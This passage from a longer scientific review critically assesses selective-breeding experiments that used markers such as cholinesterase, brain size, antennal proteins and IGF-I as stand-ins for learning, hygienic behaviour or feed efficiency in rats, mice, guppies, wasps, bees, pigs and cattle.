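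In pigs, the marker is one step further from behaviour. Catherine Larzul and colleagues in France injected six-week-old piglets with ACTH and measured their cortisol an hour later. In 2015 they reported a heritability of 0.68, higher than most estimates for trout or birds, and they have used the measurement to breed high and low lines. They want to improve robustness, the ability to stay healthy and productive in difficult conditions. They are particularly interested in the high line because cortisol helps an animal mobilise energy when it is ill or under strain. The trout researchers had initially hoped that their low line would be the more useful one.

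An injection gives every piglet the same signal, whether or not it is frightened. This removes much of the variation caused by handling and probably helps explain the high heritability. But the injection bypasses the brain, as it did in the chickens selected on their response to ACTH, so two pigs with very different readings could be equally afraid of the handler.

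## Enzymes, receptors and proteins as stand-ins for behaviour

A chemical in the brain is closer to behaviour than a hormone in the blood, so it might seem a safer marker. In the 1950s David Krech, Mark Rosenzweig and Edward Bennett, at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the enzyme acetylcholinesterase was a marker for learning ability in rats. It breaks down acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Thomas Roderick then bred rats for high and low levels of the enzyme, and the group tested them in mazes.

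### Why the Berkeley group chose the enzyme

The group was mainly interested in acetylcholine, which nerve cells need to pass on signals and which might therefore affect learning and memory. But acetylcholine breaks down quickly and is hard to measure, while the enzyme is stable. Pryor (1964), in *Brain Serotonin and Behavior in Selected Strains of Rats*, explains that the group expected the enzyme to indicate acetylcholine because brain regions with a lot of one tend to have a lot of the other. The enzyme was therefore a stand-in for acetylcholine, which was itself a stand-in for learning. The evidence linking the enzyme to acetylcholine also came from comparing brain regions, but a breeder needs to know whether animals with more of the enzyme have more acetylcholine.

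The first experiment used a box in which rats chose between alleys that were light or dark and on the left or right. No choice was consistently correct, but rats tend to follow a rule anyway. The group expected rats with more enzyme in the visual part of the cortex to follow the light, and rats with more in the part that handles touch to follow position. This prediction was wrong, but *Enzyme Concentrations in the Brain and Adjustive Behavior-Patterns* (Krech, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 1954) did report a close relationship between the enzyme and behaviour. Rats that followed position had more of the enzyme throughout the upper cortex. Because most rats begin by choosing the lighted alley, the group concluded that switching to position was the more adaptive response, and that rats with more enzyme were better learners.

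That interpretation came after the result, so it needed a new test. Robert Tryon had bred rats at Berkeley for making few or many errors in a maze, and their descendants, called S1 ("maze-bright") and S3 ("maze-dull"), still lived in the colony. The S1 rats had about 10% more enzyme per unit weight of brain than the S3 rats and also did better in three other mazes. This resembles a successful reciprocal test, but it involved only one pair of lines, whose enzyme levels could have diverged by chance.

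Markowitz and Sorrells trained 25 descendants of the two lines to choose the lighted or the dark side, using electric shock as the motivation. The "dull" S3 rats did better than the S1 rats on all four problems. If the lines differ in particular skills or in how they react to a test, there is no single trait of general learning ability for a marker to indicate.

Some physiologists doubted that a 10% difference mattered. Pryor describes Tower's 1958 objection that the brain has far more of the enzyme than it needs. Other researchers had halved the enzyme's activity in the brain without seeing obvious signs of poisoning, though they had tested behaviour only crudely.

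### Breeding for the enzyme

The group first crossed the S1 and S3 lines to test whether rats with more of the enzyme would still make fewer maze errors. Among the crossbred rats, those with more enzyme made slightly more errors.

Roderick reported the more direct test in 1960. He bred a high line and a low line from each of two stocks, selecting for enzyme activity in the cortex. Selection changed the enzyme activity in both pairs. The group then made six comparisons of maze performance between high and low lines. The low-enzyme rats made fewer errors in four of them, and the high line did better in only one, by a negligible margin.

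These results are much better evidence against the original claim that more enzyme improves learning than they are for the opposite claim. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the S1 rats had seemed clearly superior with only 10% more enzyme, and a link that strong should have been visible in Roderick's lines. The results do not establish that less enzyme improves learning, because the six comparisons came from only two pairs of lines, and drift could have favoured the low line in both.

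Roderick's measure of the enzyme was also a problem. He selected on activity per unit weight of tissue, which can rise because there is more enzyme or because there is less brain. His high lines ended up with smaller brains and bodies. When Pryor examined descendants of one pair of lines, brains averaged 1,538 milligrams in the high line and 1,749 in the low line. The high line had more enzyme per gram, but the two lines did not differ significantly in total enzyme. Roderick had therefore selected partly for small brains, much as the experimenters who made flies walk through slits had selected partly for willingness to walk.

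The same problem affects the clue that started the project. In one of Pryor's experiments, the S3 rats had about 9% more brain tissue than the S1 rats and 2% more enzyme in total, so their lower enzyme reading per gram came entirely from their heavier brains.

### A second explanation

After these failures, the Berkeley group stopped assuming that the enzyme level indicates the acetylcholine level. Since the enzyme destroys acetylcholine, a rat with a lot of the enzyme but an ordinary amount of acetylcholine might lose the acetylcholine too quickly and learn worse. The group proposed that separate genes control the two chemicals. S1 rats happened to have high levels of both, but crossing the lines separated the two traits, and Roderick's selection had changed only the enzyme level.

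This account predicted that S1 rats would have more acetylcholine than S3 rats, and that the high and low lines in each of Roderick's pairs would have about the same amount. In 1960 Bennett, Crossland, Krech and Rosenzweig measured acetylcholine in whole brains from all six lines and found this pattern. The prediction was specific and could easily have failed. The account explains why the enzyme was a poor marker for acetylcholine, but the single S1 and S3 pair was still the only evidence in these lines that acetylcholine improves maze learning.

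Richard Olson, also at Berkeley, ran a harder test by repeating Tryon's experiment. He bred rats for few or many errors in one maze, the Lashley III, and measured both chemicals in every generation. Maze performance changed readily, but the lines did not diverge in the predicted direction in their levels of either chemical. In one of his two pairs of lines, the maze-dull rats had more of both.

| Lines | Basis of selection | Enzyme per gram | Acetylcholine | Maze performance |
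|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and S3 | Maze errors | Higher in S1 | Higher in S1 | S1 better |
| Roderick's two pairs | Enzyme in the cortex | Higher in high lines | About equal | Low lines better in four of six comparisons |
| Olson's line II | Maze errors | Higher in dull rats | Higher in dull rats | Bright rats better |
| Olson's line V | Maze errors | No difference | No difference | Bright rats better |

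Pryor thought it premature to reject the acetylcholine account on the basis of Olson's result. Olson's rats were wilder than the S1 and S3 rats, and nobody knew whether his bright rats were good at any other maze. Olson might have selected for exploration, hunger or calmness in the apparatus. These objections are reasonable, but they also apply to Tryon's experiment, which provided the best evidence for the account.

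Drugs can test the idea without breeding. Stratton and Petrinovich (1963), in *Post-trial injections of an anti-cholinesterase drug and maze learning*, gave maze-bright and maze-dull rats physostigmine, which blocks cholinesterase, after each day's trials. The lowest dose had no significant effect, larger doses improved learning, and the highest doses disrupted performance. The best dose was higher for the dull rats, as one might expect if they started with less acetylcholine. This is good evidence that the enzyme can affect learning, but it also suggests a best level. Selection for less enzyme might then improve learning at first and later impair it, which the formula for a correlated response cannot predict.

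Comparisons between other strains give the account little support. When two strains were bred for fast and slow learning in an avoidance task, the slow learners had more acetylcholine in the brain, but the enzyme was similar in both. *Interstrain comparison of avoidance behavior and neurochemical parameters of brain cholinergic function* compared five rat strains and found no correlation between avoidance learning and either the amount of acetylcholine or how fast the brain replaced it. With only five strains, a correlation must be about 0.88 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a fairly strong one.

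More recent evidence links better learning to less enzyme in one part of the brain. Mooney-Leber, Zeid and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic Differences in Dorsal Hippocampus Acetylcholinesterase Activity Predict Contextual Fear Learning*, gave mice of 20 inbred strains mild shocks in a chamber and put them back in it a day later. Strains with more enzyme in the dorsal hippocampus, a region that processes information about places, froze less, with a correlation of −0.50. Enzyme levels in the ventral hippocampus and the cerebellum were unrelated to freezing. The Berkeley group had concentrated on the cortex, so it may have measured the wrong region.

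But freezing may not measure only learning. Strains with more enzyme in the dorsal hippocampus also froze less right after the shocks and in an unfamiliar chamber, so they may be less inclined to freeze in general. Mooney-Leber and colleagues also compared the enzyme with 2,025 measurements in a public database and found that it was associated with more errors in another maze. They accepted correlations with a p-value below 0.01, which would produce about 20 matches by chance. They found exactly 20 for the dorsal hippocampus, so the maze result adds almost no evidence that the enzyme is related to learning.

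Pryor's own search for a better marker had a similar problem. He compared three pairs of lines and found two enzymes whose activity per gram was higher in the better maze performers of every pair. One helps make serotonin, and the other makes GABA, a chemical that reduces nerve cell activity. But a measurement unrelated to maze performance would still have about a one in eight chance of being higher in the better performers of all three pairs. Pryor compared 13 brain measurements, so one or two such matches would be unsurprising. Breeding for either enzyme would have properly tested its link to maze performance.

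### Training changes the enzyme too

The Berkeley group accidentally discovered another weakness in the early correlations. Rosenzweig and Bennett (1996), in *Psychobiology of plasticity*, recall checking the link between the enzyme and problem solving across six behaviour tests. Rats given harder problems had more enzyme in the cortex than rats given easier ones, and untrained rats had the least. The group then trained some rats and left their littermates untrained, and the trained rats developed more of the enzyme. Some of the correlation between enzyme and performance could therefore have come from the rats' experience, which their offspring would not inherit.

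The group then replaced training with different kinds of housing. Some rats lived together in a large cage with objects that changed daily, and others lived alone in bare cages. Enrichment raised the total enzyme in the cortex, but it raised the cortex's weight proportionally more. Enriched rats therefore had less enzyme per gram than isolated ones, although they did better when the experimenters repeatedly reversed which choice was correct. A breeder who used enzyme per gram to find good learners in a mixed group of these rats would have tended to choose the isolated ones.

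This discovery became much more influential than the marker. It was early evidence that experience changes the structure of the brain, and other laboratories later confirmed it in several species. Breeders must therefore give candidate parents the same housing and training before measuring their brains. Measuring the enzyme also requires killing the rat, so breeders have to choose parents by measuring their relatives, or measure the rats after they have bred.

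### Rats sensitive to an enzyme blocker

In the late 1970s David Overstreet, Roger Russell and colleagues at Flinders University in Australia selected rats for their response to a drug instead of for their enzyme levels. The drug, diisopropyl fluorophosphate (DFP), is related to nerve gas and blocks acetylcholinesterase, so acetylcholine builds up. Rats given DFP become colder, drink less and lose weight. The researchers bred one line from the rats that reacted most and another from those that reacted least.

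The Flinders Sensitive Line became much more sensitive to DFP, while the Flinders Resistant Line stayed close to ordinary rats. The two lines have similar amounts of the enzyme that DFP blocks. But sensitive rats also react strongly to drugs that stimulate acetylcholine receptors directly, and they have more of these receptors in some brain regions. Selecting rats by their reaction to DFP had therefore changed their response to acetylcholine.

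This breeding did not originally target depression. Overstreet became interested in it later because people with depression also tend to react strongly to drugs that increase the effects of acetylcholine. The Flinders rats are therefore weaker evidence for a marker than an experiment designed to change depression-like behaviour would be. Depression has many symptoms, so researchers who examine an existing line can expect to find a few by chance.

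The sensitive rats do resemble depressed people in several ways. They eat less, weigh less and move less than resistant rats. They also have more rapid-eye-movement sleep and enter it sooner. In the forced swim test, which puts a rat in a cylinder of water with no way out, they stop struggling sooner. Long treatment with antidepressants makes them struggle more, so they are useful for screening drugs.

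However, in a 2005 review, Overstreet and colleagues concluded that the rats have normal cognitive function and respond normally to rewards. They drink sweet solutions as readily as other rats unless researchers first subject them to weeks of mild stress. This is a large gap in the rats as a model of depression, because loss of pleasure is one of the two core symptoms in people. The reviewers also found little sign of the overactive stress-hormone system that is common in depressed patients.

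Even the swim-test result may not depend on sensitivity to acetylcholine. Overstreet and colleagues crossed the two lines and reported in 1994 that immobility in the water correlated with sensitivity to a serotonin drug, but not with sensitivity to an acetylcholine drug. The lines differ in both sensitivities, so without the crosses the researchers could easily have attributed the immobility to the trait they had selected for. Genetic drift may have caused the serotonin difference, or DFP sensitivity may depend partly on genes that also affect serotonin.

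### Proteins in honeybee antennae

A honeybee experiment had a better result than any of the rat experiments, though it used markers quite differently. Some colonies are good at finding dead or diseased young and removing them from the hive, which limits infections and parasitic mites. Beekeepers call this *hygienic behaviour* and measure it by freezing patches of sealed young with liquid nitrogen and counting how many the workers have removed a day later.

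Guarna, Hoover and colleagues (2017), in *Peptide biomarkers used for the selective breeding of a complex polygenic trait*, selected honeybee colonies on the levels of 13 proteins in the workers' antennae. Earlier research had linked the levels of these proteins to hygienic behaviour or resistance to mites. DNA markers are less dependable in honeybees than in most animals because bees' genes are reshuffled unusually fast, which soon separates a marker from the gene it is supposed to indicate.

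The researchers tested 635 colonies from 38 beekeeping businesses in western Canada. The median colony cleared 64% of the frozen young. For three generations, they bred one stock from colonies with the best behaviour scores and another from colonies with the most promising proteins. A third, unselected stock was the control.

Direct selection raised hygienic behaviour the most. Selection on the proteins also raised it significantly between the first and third generations, while the unselected stock did not change. The trait was highly heritable in these bees, at about 0.56, so there was little room for selection on the proteins to outperform direct selection.

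Both selected stocks also resisted disease better, which is what beekeepers ultimately want from hygienic behaviour. Guarna and colleagues gave some colonies comb infected with American foulbrood, a bacterial disease of the young, and others about 300 *Varroa* mites each. Colonies from either selected stock survived better than unselected colonies or commercial ones from New Zealand, and honey production did not differ significantly.

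However, the comparison with unselected bees probably overstates the benefit of selecting on the proteins. Both selected stocks started from 100 colonies that had the highest behaviour scores in their apiaries and cleared 85% of the frozen young on average, while the unselected stock came from colonies picked at random. The protein-selected bees had therefore already been through one round of direct selection for the behaviour, which could account for some of their advantage in behaviour and survival. The increase from the first to the third generation is better evidence that selecting on the proteins works, although there was only one stock of each kind.

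Guarna and colleagues also relied on behaviour scores. In each generation, they used the scores of the directly selected colonies to recalculate which proteins best predicted behaviour. Bohren and colleagues had recommended such updating for genetic correlations. It allowed the bee breeders to drop a protein that had stopped predicting hygienic behaviour, whereas Roderick selected on the same enzyme throughout.

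This reduces the practical advantage of the markers, because somebody still has to freeze and count young bees in every generation. The method could save work if one group tested behaviour and many other breeders used the resulting panel, since those breeders would only need to send bee samples to a laboratory. To find out how long the proteins remain useful without new behaviour tests, researchers would have to choose one panel and select on it unchanged for several generations.

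## Brain size and learning in guppies and mice

An enzyme is only one of thousands of components in a brain, so a breeder who wants better learners might do better to select for the size of the whole brain. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and others at Uppsala University reported breeding guppies, which are small tropical fish, for large or small brains. After two generations, the two lines differed by about 9% in brain size but not in body size. Large-brained females did better in a test of number learning, but large-brained males did not.

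### Breeding guppies for brain size

In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) describe how they bred guppies for brain size relative to body length. They started with three separate populations of 75 pairs. Because they couldn't weigh a living guppy's brain, they let each pair produce at least two clutches of young before killing the parents and weighing their brains. Each fish's score was the difference between its brain weight and the weight expected for its body length. In each population, they added up the two parents' scores, then bred a large-brained line from the young of the 15 highest-scoring pairs and a small-brained line from the young of the 15 lowest.

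The realized heritability of relative brain size was about 0.45 in males. Given that heritability and two generations of such strict selection, the 9% gap between the lines should amount to a little under two standard deviations. The larger brains also had drawbacks, as these fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young.

### The dispute over the number test

In the number test, each fish lived alone in a tank with a card on each side, one showing two symbols and the other four. During training, food appeared beside only one of the numbers. The experimenters later put up the cards without food and recorded which side the fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often than small-brained females, a difference that would arise by chance about six times in a thousand.

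Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that the test had measured cognition. They suggested that small-brained fish might have fed less during training and so had fewer chances to learn, or that large-brained fish might have been hungrier because brains use so much energy. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that the fish got no other food and all of them ate every day. In a separate test of 24 females, the lines did not differ significantly in how often they ate an unfamiliar pellet, and the small-brained fish ate it slightly more often. This is good evidence against the idea that small-brained fish went unfed. But a fish must also visit the side without food to learn the difference between the cards, and eating every day does not prove that it did.

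The group had also checked for an inborn preference for one of the numbers, but in different fish from those it trained. Kotrschal and colleagues argued that this did not matter, because both samples were drawn at random from the same replicate lines. The untrained lines did not differ significantly (p = 0.192), while the trained lines did (p = 0.006). But these two results do not show that training had a significant effect. If the untrained fish leaned in the same direction as the trained ones, chance could easily explain the difference between the two results. Comparing trained and untrained fish directly would be a better test.

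Another objection was that the symbols changed size between training and testing, a standard practice that stops fish from relying on size instead of number. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the change might hide a real difference between the lines but could not create one. That is probably right if the lines react to change in the same way, but they may not. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, linked larger brains in these guppies to a more proactive personality. The trout experiments showed how much such differences can affect an animal's response to a change in its tank.

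Healy and Rowe also suggested that large-brained fish might simply notice the cards more, because a larger brain has a larger optic tectum, the region that processes vision. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that selection had enlarged all the main brain regions in proportion, whereas a shift from smell to sight should have changed the proportions. Later work found that the large- and small-brained lines see equally sharply, which further weakens the objection, although an animal can see a card clearly and still pay it little attention.

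### Mazes and reversals

The males' result in the number test could mean that brain size matters less for learning in males, or that food is a poor reward for them. To find out which, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues used a female as the reward. Once a day for 14 days, they put 36 males, six from each line, into a metre-long maze with two dead ends. A male that reached the far end could spend three minutes with the female.

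Over the last three days, large-brained males took 47 seconds on average to get through the maze, and small-brained males took 86. The two groups were equally quick to leave the start, so motivation is unlikely to explain the difference. The lines also did not differ in swimming speed in other tests.

It is less certain that the large-brained males learned faster. Their times fell more steeply, but they also tended to be slower on the first day, and without that day the difference in steepness falls just short of significance (p = 0.064). The analysis of the last three days also treated the 108 runs almost as if they were independent, although they came from 36 fish and only six lines. With three lines of each kind, all the large-brained lines would outperform all the small-brained lines by chance once in 20 experiments. The result is good evidence for a link between brain size and maze performance,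 but not as strong as the reported p-value of 0.003 suggests.

Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) set a harder task in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*. They trained 96 females from the seventh generation to push aside a red or a yellow disc to reach food, then switched the rewarded colour every 30 trials, ten times in all. An animal that works out the rule should adapt faster with each switch. In an earlier experiment with a single switch, large-brained fish had done better.

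Within each block of 30 trials, large-brained females improved more steeply than small-brained ones. They also made more errors on the first trial after a switch, which Boussard and colleagues interpreted as better memory. This is plausible because each switch followed a two-day break, and a fish that remembered the old colour well would choose it. But better memory for the old colour could by itself account for the apparently faster learning, because the large-brained females started lower after a switch and both groups performed equally well by the last day of each block. Across all trials, large-brained females were not significantly more accurate than small-brained ones.

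Brain size also seems to affect how guppies deal with danger. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* describes tests in which large-brained females spent less time inspecting a model predator, a behaviour that is risky with a real one. Males showed no difference. Boussard and colleagues cite evidence that large-brained guppies survive better among predators. Their better survival could come from caution as easily as from intelligence.

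### Tests that found no difference

In the first stage of the experiment by Boussard and colleagues, before any switch, the lines learned the colours equally well. By the last day, small-brained females chose correctly 93% of the time and large-brained females 98%. The task was so easy that it could hardly have revealed an advantage. Adapting to repeated switches was too hard for both lines. They made more errors as the switches went on, so the test could not show which line was better at finding the rule.

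De Meester and colleagues (2025), in *Individual recognition in guppies does not require large brains*, tested whether larger brains help guppies tell each other apart. In one experiment, 48 fish could spend time near either a companion of more than a year or a stranger from the same line. Guppies generally preferred the companion, and brain size made no difference. In a second experiment, 60 fish had 21 feeding sessions in which food always appeared near the same one of two unfamiliar guppies. Neither line learned to prefer that guppy, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of brain size.

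The companion test therefore gives the most informative of these null results. With about 24 fish of each kind, it could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, but not a small one. It also measured preference, and a fish may recognise a companion without choosing to stay near it. So although several tests found no difference, the guppy lines provide little firm evidence of decoupling.

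These learning tests compared the selected lines only with each other, so they don't show whether large-brained fish learn better than ordinary guppies. As with the quail and their stress hormones, most of the difference could come from the line a breeder would not want, which here is the small-brained one.

### Selecting on one brain region

At Stockholm University, Kolm's group later bred guppies for the size of the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, relative to the rest. The telencephalon is important for learning, memory and decisions, so it should be a more specific marker than the whole brain. The group again used three replicates and bred from the top and bottom fifth. *Experimental mosaic brain evolution improves main executive function abilities in the guppy*, by Triki, Fong and colleagues, describes tests on 48 males from the fifth generation. The telencephalon was 9.6%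 larger in the large line than in the small line, while total brain size did not differ significantly.

The researchers predicted that a larger telencephalon would help with adapting to change, self-control and working memory. They tested self-control by putting food in a transparent tube. To reach it, a fish had to swim round to an open end instead of bumping into the wall. To test working memory, they had the fish watch an object move behind a screen and then find it.

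| Task | Ability | Large telencephalon | Small telencephalon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which colour has food | Simple learning | 79% learned | 74% learned |
| Relearning after the colours switch | Flexibility | 63% learned | 48% learned |
| Reaching food in a transparent tube | Self-control | 37% of attempts correct | 32% of attempts correct |
| Finding a hidden object | Working memory | 60% of choices correct | 49% of choices correct |

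The two lines did not differ significantly in simple learning, but the large line did better in the other three tasks. This design is more convincing than the original number test because if the large line had merely been hungrier, bolder or better at seeing colours, it should have done better in simple learning too.

The working-memory result is fairly strong, because guessing would give 50% and only the large line did significantly better than that. In the tube test, the averages were close, but the large line improved with practice while the small line got worse. The evidence on flexibility is weak, because the percentages correspond to about 12 of 19 fish against 8 of 17, a gap that chance could easily produce. The group's analysis, which also accounted for how quickly the fish learned, just reached significance (p = 0.039), but its margin of error is much narrower than normally expected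 from 20 successes.

A study of 59 females from the third generation has a similar problem. Neither telencephalon size nor learning differed significantly between the lines yet, so Triki, Granell-Ruiz and colleagues compared individuals instead in *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species*. Fish with a larger optic tectum learned the colours faster at first, and fish with a relatively larger telencephalon adapted faster when the colours switched. Total brain size was unrelated to either task. The link with the optic tectum would support Healy and Rowe's suggestion about noticing the cards. But the analysis estimated its margins of error from a handful of groups of fish, which tends to make them too small. With a more usual estimate for 58 fish, the telencephalon result would be compatible with no effect.

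*Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* reports that shoals from the large-telencephalon lines made faster decisions under threat, but *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* reports no effect on how shoals move together.

### Mice with large and small brains

Breeders were selecting mice for brain weight half a century before the guppy experiments. Thomas Roderick, who had bred the Berkeley rats for high and low cholinesterase, later worked on such mice at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine. Wimer and Prater (1966), in *Some behavioral differences in mice genetically selected for high and low brain weight*, reported that the lines behaved differently, and Wimer, Roderick and Wimer (1969), in *Supplementary report*, added more comparisons. Jensen's *Generality of learning differences in brain-weight-selected mice* (1977)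 addressed the breeder's question of whether heavier brains improved learning in general.

Experiments tested learning in mice from three separate selections for brain weight. One selection had produced high and low lines, another a low line, and the third, from different founders, a high line. Each had unselected controls. All the mice were raised in enriched cages and then took four learning tests, including a water maze and two kinds of avoidance training. In every selection, the lines differed reliably in how fast they learned each task, but the heavier-brained mice were not consistently faster, either across the tasks within one selection or across the selections on one task.

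Genetic drift would produce this pattern, in which lines differ clearly but in no consistent direction. This is some of the best evidence of decoupling from the brain-size experiments, because the tests were sensitive enough to detect differences and still showed no general advantage.

A group at Moscow State University got a more favourable result. *Cognitive Test Solution in Mice with Different Brain Weights after Atomoxetine* (Perepelkina and Poletaeva, 2023) describes three successive experiments in which the group selected mice for brain weight. In all three, large-brained mice did better in learning and problem-solving tests, while small-brained mice were more anxious and reacted more strongly to stress. The differences persisted for more than a dozen generations after selection stopped. When the group instead bred mice for solving such problems, brain weight rose, which also supports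 a link.

The main difficulty is separating intelligence from fear. In the group's "puzzle box", a mouse tries to escape from a brightly lit compartment into a dark one through an underpass. The experimenters first leave the underpass open, then cover it with wood shavings, and finally block it with a plug that the mouse can pull out. None of the 16 untreated small-brained mice removed the plug at the first attempt, a significantly lower proportion than among the large-brained mice.

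But other mice had received a week of injections of atomoxetine, a drug that increases the effect of noradrenaline in the brain. Some of the small-brained mice given the drug solved the plug stage, while fewer large-brained mice solved it than without the drug. Perepelkina and Poletaeva think the drug may have made the large-brained mice more or less fearful, but are unsure which. If a drug can change the results this much without changing which line has the larger brain, the puzzle box does not measure intelligence alone. Small-brained mice might fail because they are too anxious to try.

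### A failed attempt in wasps

The most thorough negative result comes from *Nasonia*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Van der Woude, Groothuis and Smid (2019), in *No gains for bigger brains*, bred three large-brained, three small-brained and three control lines. Because the brain almost fills a wasp's head, they could select living females by head width relative to body length. After 25 generations of selection and several more without it, the brain's main processing tissue was 16% larger by volume in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained ones.

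In a memory test, wasps laid eggs in pupae while smelling either vanilla or chocolate, and were then exposed to the other smell without any pupae. One, three and five days later, the wasps chose between the two smells. Large-brained wasps remembered no better than small-brained ones. They also died younger, and learning shortened their lives further.

The experiment tested several hundred wasps from each line, with three replicates, so a large benefit for this kind of memory is unlikely. Other abilities might have improved, as the guppies' results varied from task to task. *What are the costs of learning?* describes the reverse experiment, in which *Nasonia* lines were selected for fast learning. Within ten generations they learned associations faster, but neither their brains nor any individual brain region was larger than in control wasps.

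### Size and the working parts of a brain

Brain size still has a better record than cholinesterase as a marker of learning ability, plausibly because a larger brain requires more tissue, which usually includes more neurons. By contrast, a gene variant can raise the activity of one enzyme without changing the rest of the brain.

Breeding guppies for larger brains also gave them more neurons, or nerve cells. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) examined 53 females from the fifth generation. They ground the brains down to loose cell nuclei and stained these to count the ones from neurons. Large-brained females had brains about 15.4% heavier, with 11.9% more neurons at a similar density, so the extra size was not just fluid or supporting cells. The telencephalon also contained more neurons.

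However, a neuron count does not measure how well the neurons work together. Marhounová and colleagues list other things that affect what a brain can do, including the number of connections, the distance between neurons, the speed of signals, and the variety of cell types and signalling molecules. Across species, brain size can be a poor guide even to the number of neurons. A parrot or songbird has on average about twice as many neurons as a primate with a brain of the same size. Brains of the same size probably differ less in neuron number within one species, but a breeder who selects for size does not select directly for how the neurons are connected.

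The difference in brain size between the guppy lines may also have a relatively simple genetic basis. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* traces the difference to the activity of a gene best known for its role in blood vessels. If one gene accounts for much of the difference, its other effects or a neighbouring gene could also have changed learning. The three replicates cannot rule this out, because they all descended from the same wild population.

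## Blood and milk markers for growth, fatness and efficiency

Experiments on farm traits can give clearer answers about a marker than most behaviour experiments, because a farmer can weigh a chicken's fat or a bull's feed. Breeders have tried a hormone as a marker for feed efficiency in pigs and cattle, fat particles in the blood as a marker for fatness in chickens, and urea in milk as a marker for nitrogen pollution from dairy cows.

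### Residual feed intake

The usual measure of feed efficiency is the feed conversion ratio, the kilograms of feed an animal eats for each kilogram it gains. *Biological Sources of Variation in Residual Feed Intake in Beef Cattle* (Lancaster, 2008) explains that this ratio is a poor guide for cattle breeders because fast-growing animals tend to have good ratios. Breeding for a better ratio therefore also produces bigger cows, which need more feed for the rest of their lives.

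Koch and others proposed *residual feed intake* in 1963 to avoid this problem. Researchers record what each animal in a group eats, then use regression to estimate how much an animal of its weight and growth rate would normally eat. Residual feed intake is the animal's actual intake minus this expected intake. If bulls of a certain size and growth rate normally eat 10 kilograms a day and one of them eats 9.5, its residual feed intake is −0.5 kilograms a day, so it is more efficient than average. Australian researchers call the same measure net feed intake.

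Residual feed intake in beef cattle has a heritability of 0.3 to 0.4 and would respond well to direct selection, but it is expensive to measure. Cattle normally eat from a shared trough, so researchers have to give each animal its own feeder. In Lancaster's experiments, Angus calves spent three to five weeks getting used to the diet before researchers weighed their feed for another ten or eleven weeks. Carstens, Hill and colleagues state in *The Use of Insulin-like Growth Factor I (IGF-I) as an Indicator Trait* that this cost still limits selection for feed efficiency in the American beef industry. A blood test that could replace these feeding trials would be very valuable.

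### IGF-I in young pigs

The main candidate has been insulin-like growth factor I (IGF-I), a growth-promoting hormone made mostly in the liver. In nine trials on young pigs, its genetic correlation with the feed conversion ratio averaged 0.65, so pigs with genes for less IGF-I tended to need less feed per kilogram gained. The phenotypic correlation averaged only 0.15, but a low value is to be expected even for a useful marker. If both traits have a heritability of about 0.3 and the environment adds nothing to the relationship, a genetic correlation of 0.65 produces a phenotypic correlation of only about 0.2.

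Two pig breeding programmes support the genetic link between IGF-I and residual feed intake. Iowa State University researchers selected pigs for low residual feed intake, and Bunter, Cai and colleagues (2010) reported in *Selection to reduce residual feed intake in pigs produces a correlated response* that IGF-I also fell. They had estimated a genetic correlation of 0.63 (standard error 0.15) between the two traits, and the responses to selection implied 0.84. A French programme bred one line for high and another for low residual feed intake for eight generations. Gilbert, Louveau and colleagues (2017) reported in *Juvenile IGF-I Response in INRA RFI Selection Lines Partly Reflects Changes* that IGF-I in blood taken from piglets shortly after weaning differed clearly between the lines.

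Drift alone would move IGF-I in the predicted direction in both programmes one time in four, so the lines are fairly weak evidence by themselves. They are more convincing because they agree with the correlations estimated from relatives.

However, both programmes are reciprocal tests, so they do not show what would happen if a breeder selected pigs on IGF-I. In the French results, part of the difference in IGF-I came from how fast the piglets grew just after weaning, when many piglets eat badly. A breeder who chose piglets with low IGF-I might therefore partly be choosing those that had coped poorly with weaning. Some of the difference remained after Gilbert and colleagues allowed for growth, so growth cannot be the whole explanation.

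Bunter and colleagues recommend using IGF-I as a source of information before a pig's growth and feed records are available. The evidence supports this more modest use better than it supports replacing those records.

### IGF-I in Angus cattle

The hormone IGF-I looked promising in cattle at first. In *Genetic and phenotypic relationships between insulin-like growth factor-I*, Moore, Johnston and colleagues (2005) analysed blood from 6,520 Australian Angus cattle. They estimated that IGF-I had a heritability of 0.35 and a genetic correlation of 0.41 with residual feed intake. They concluded that selecting for less IGF-I would produce leaner, more efficient cattle. But the correlation had a standard error of 0.21, so its true value could have been anywhere from about zero to 0.8.

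Australia's genetic evaluation of beef cattle already combined IGF-I readings with feed records to estimate breeding values for feed efficiency, and breeders could buy a commercial test. Carstens and colleagues, advising the American beef industry, recommended against using the hormone in genetic evaluations for the time being. The relationship was inconsistent in crossbred cattle and in *Bos indicus* breeds, which include the humped cattle of hot climates, and newer Australian results showed lower correlations. They also worried about possible harm to reproduction and marbling, the fat within the meat. Even in the breeds where the marker seemed to work, they estimated that it explained about 35% of the genetic variation in residual feed intake. The 2005 correlation implies even less, about 17%.

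Jeyaruban, Johnston and Graser (2009), in *Genetic association of net feed intake measured at two stages*, then estimated the correlation separately for two ages. It was 0.18 (standard error 0.11) in bulls and heifers under a year old, and −0.14 (standard error 0.18) in older steers being fattened in feedlots. Neither differs clearly from zero. If both are right, selecting for less IGF-I would make young cattle slightly more efficient and feedlot cattle slightly less so. Even in young cattle, selecting on IGF-I would achieve only about 17% of the gain per generation that selecting on feed intake itself would. Jeyaruban and colleagues concluded that IGF-I would have "limited use" as an indicator, which removed most of the reason for using the test.

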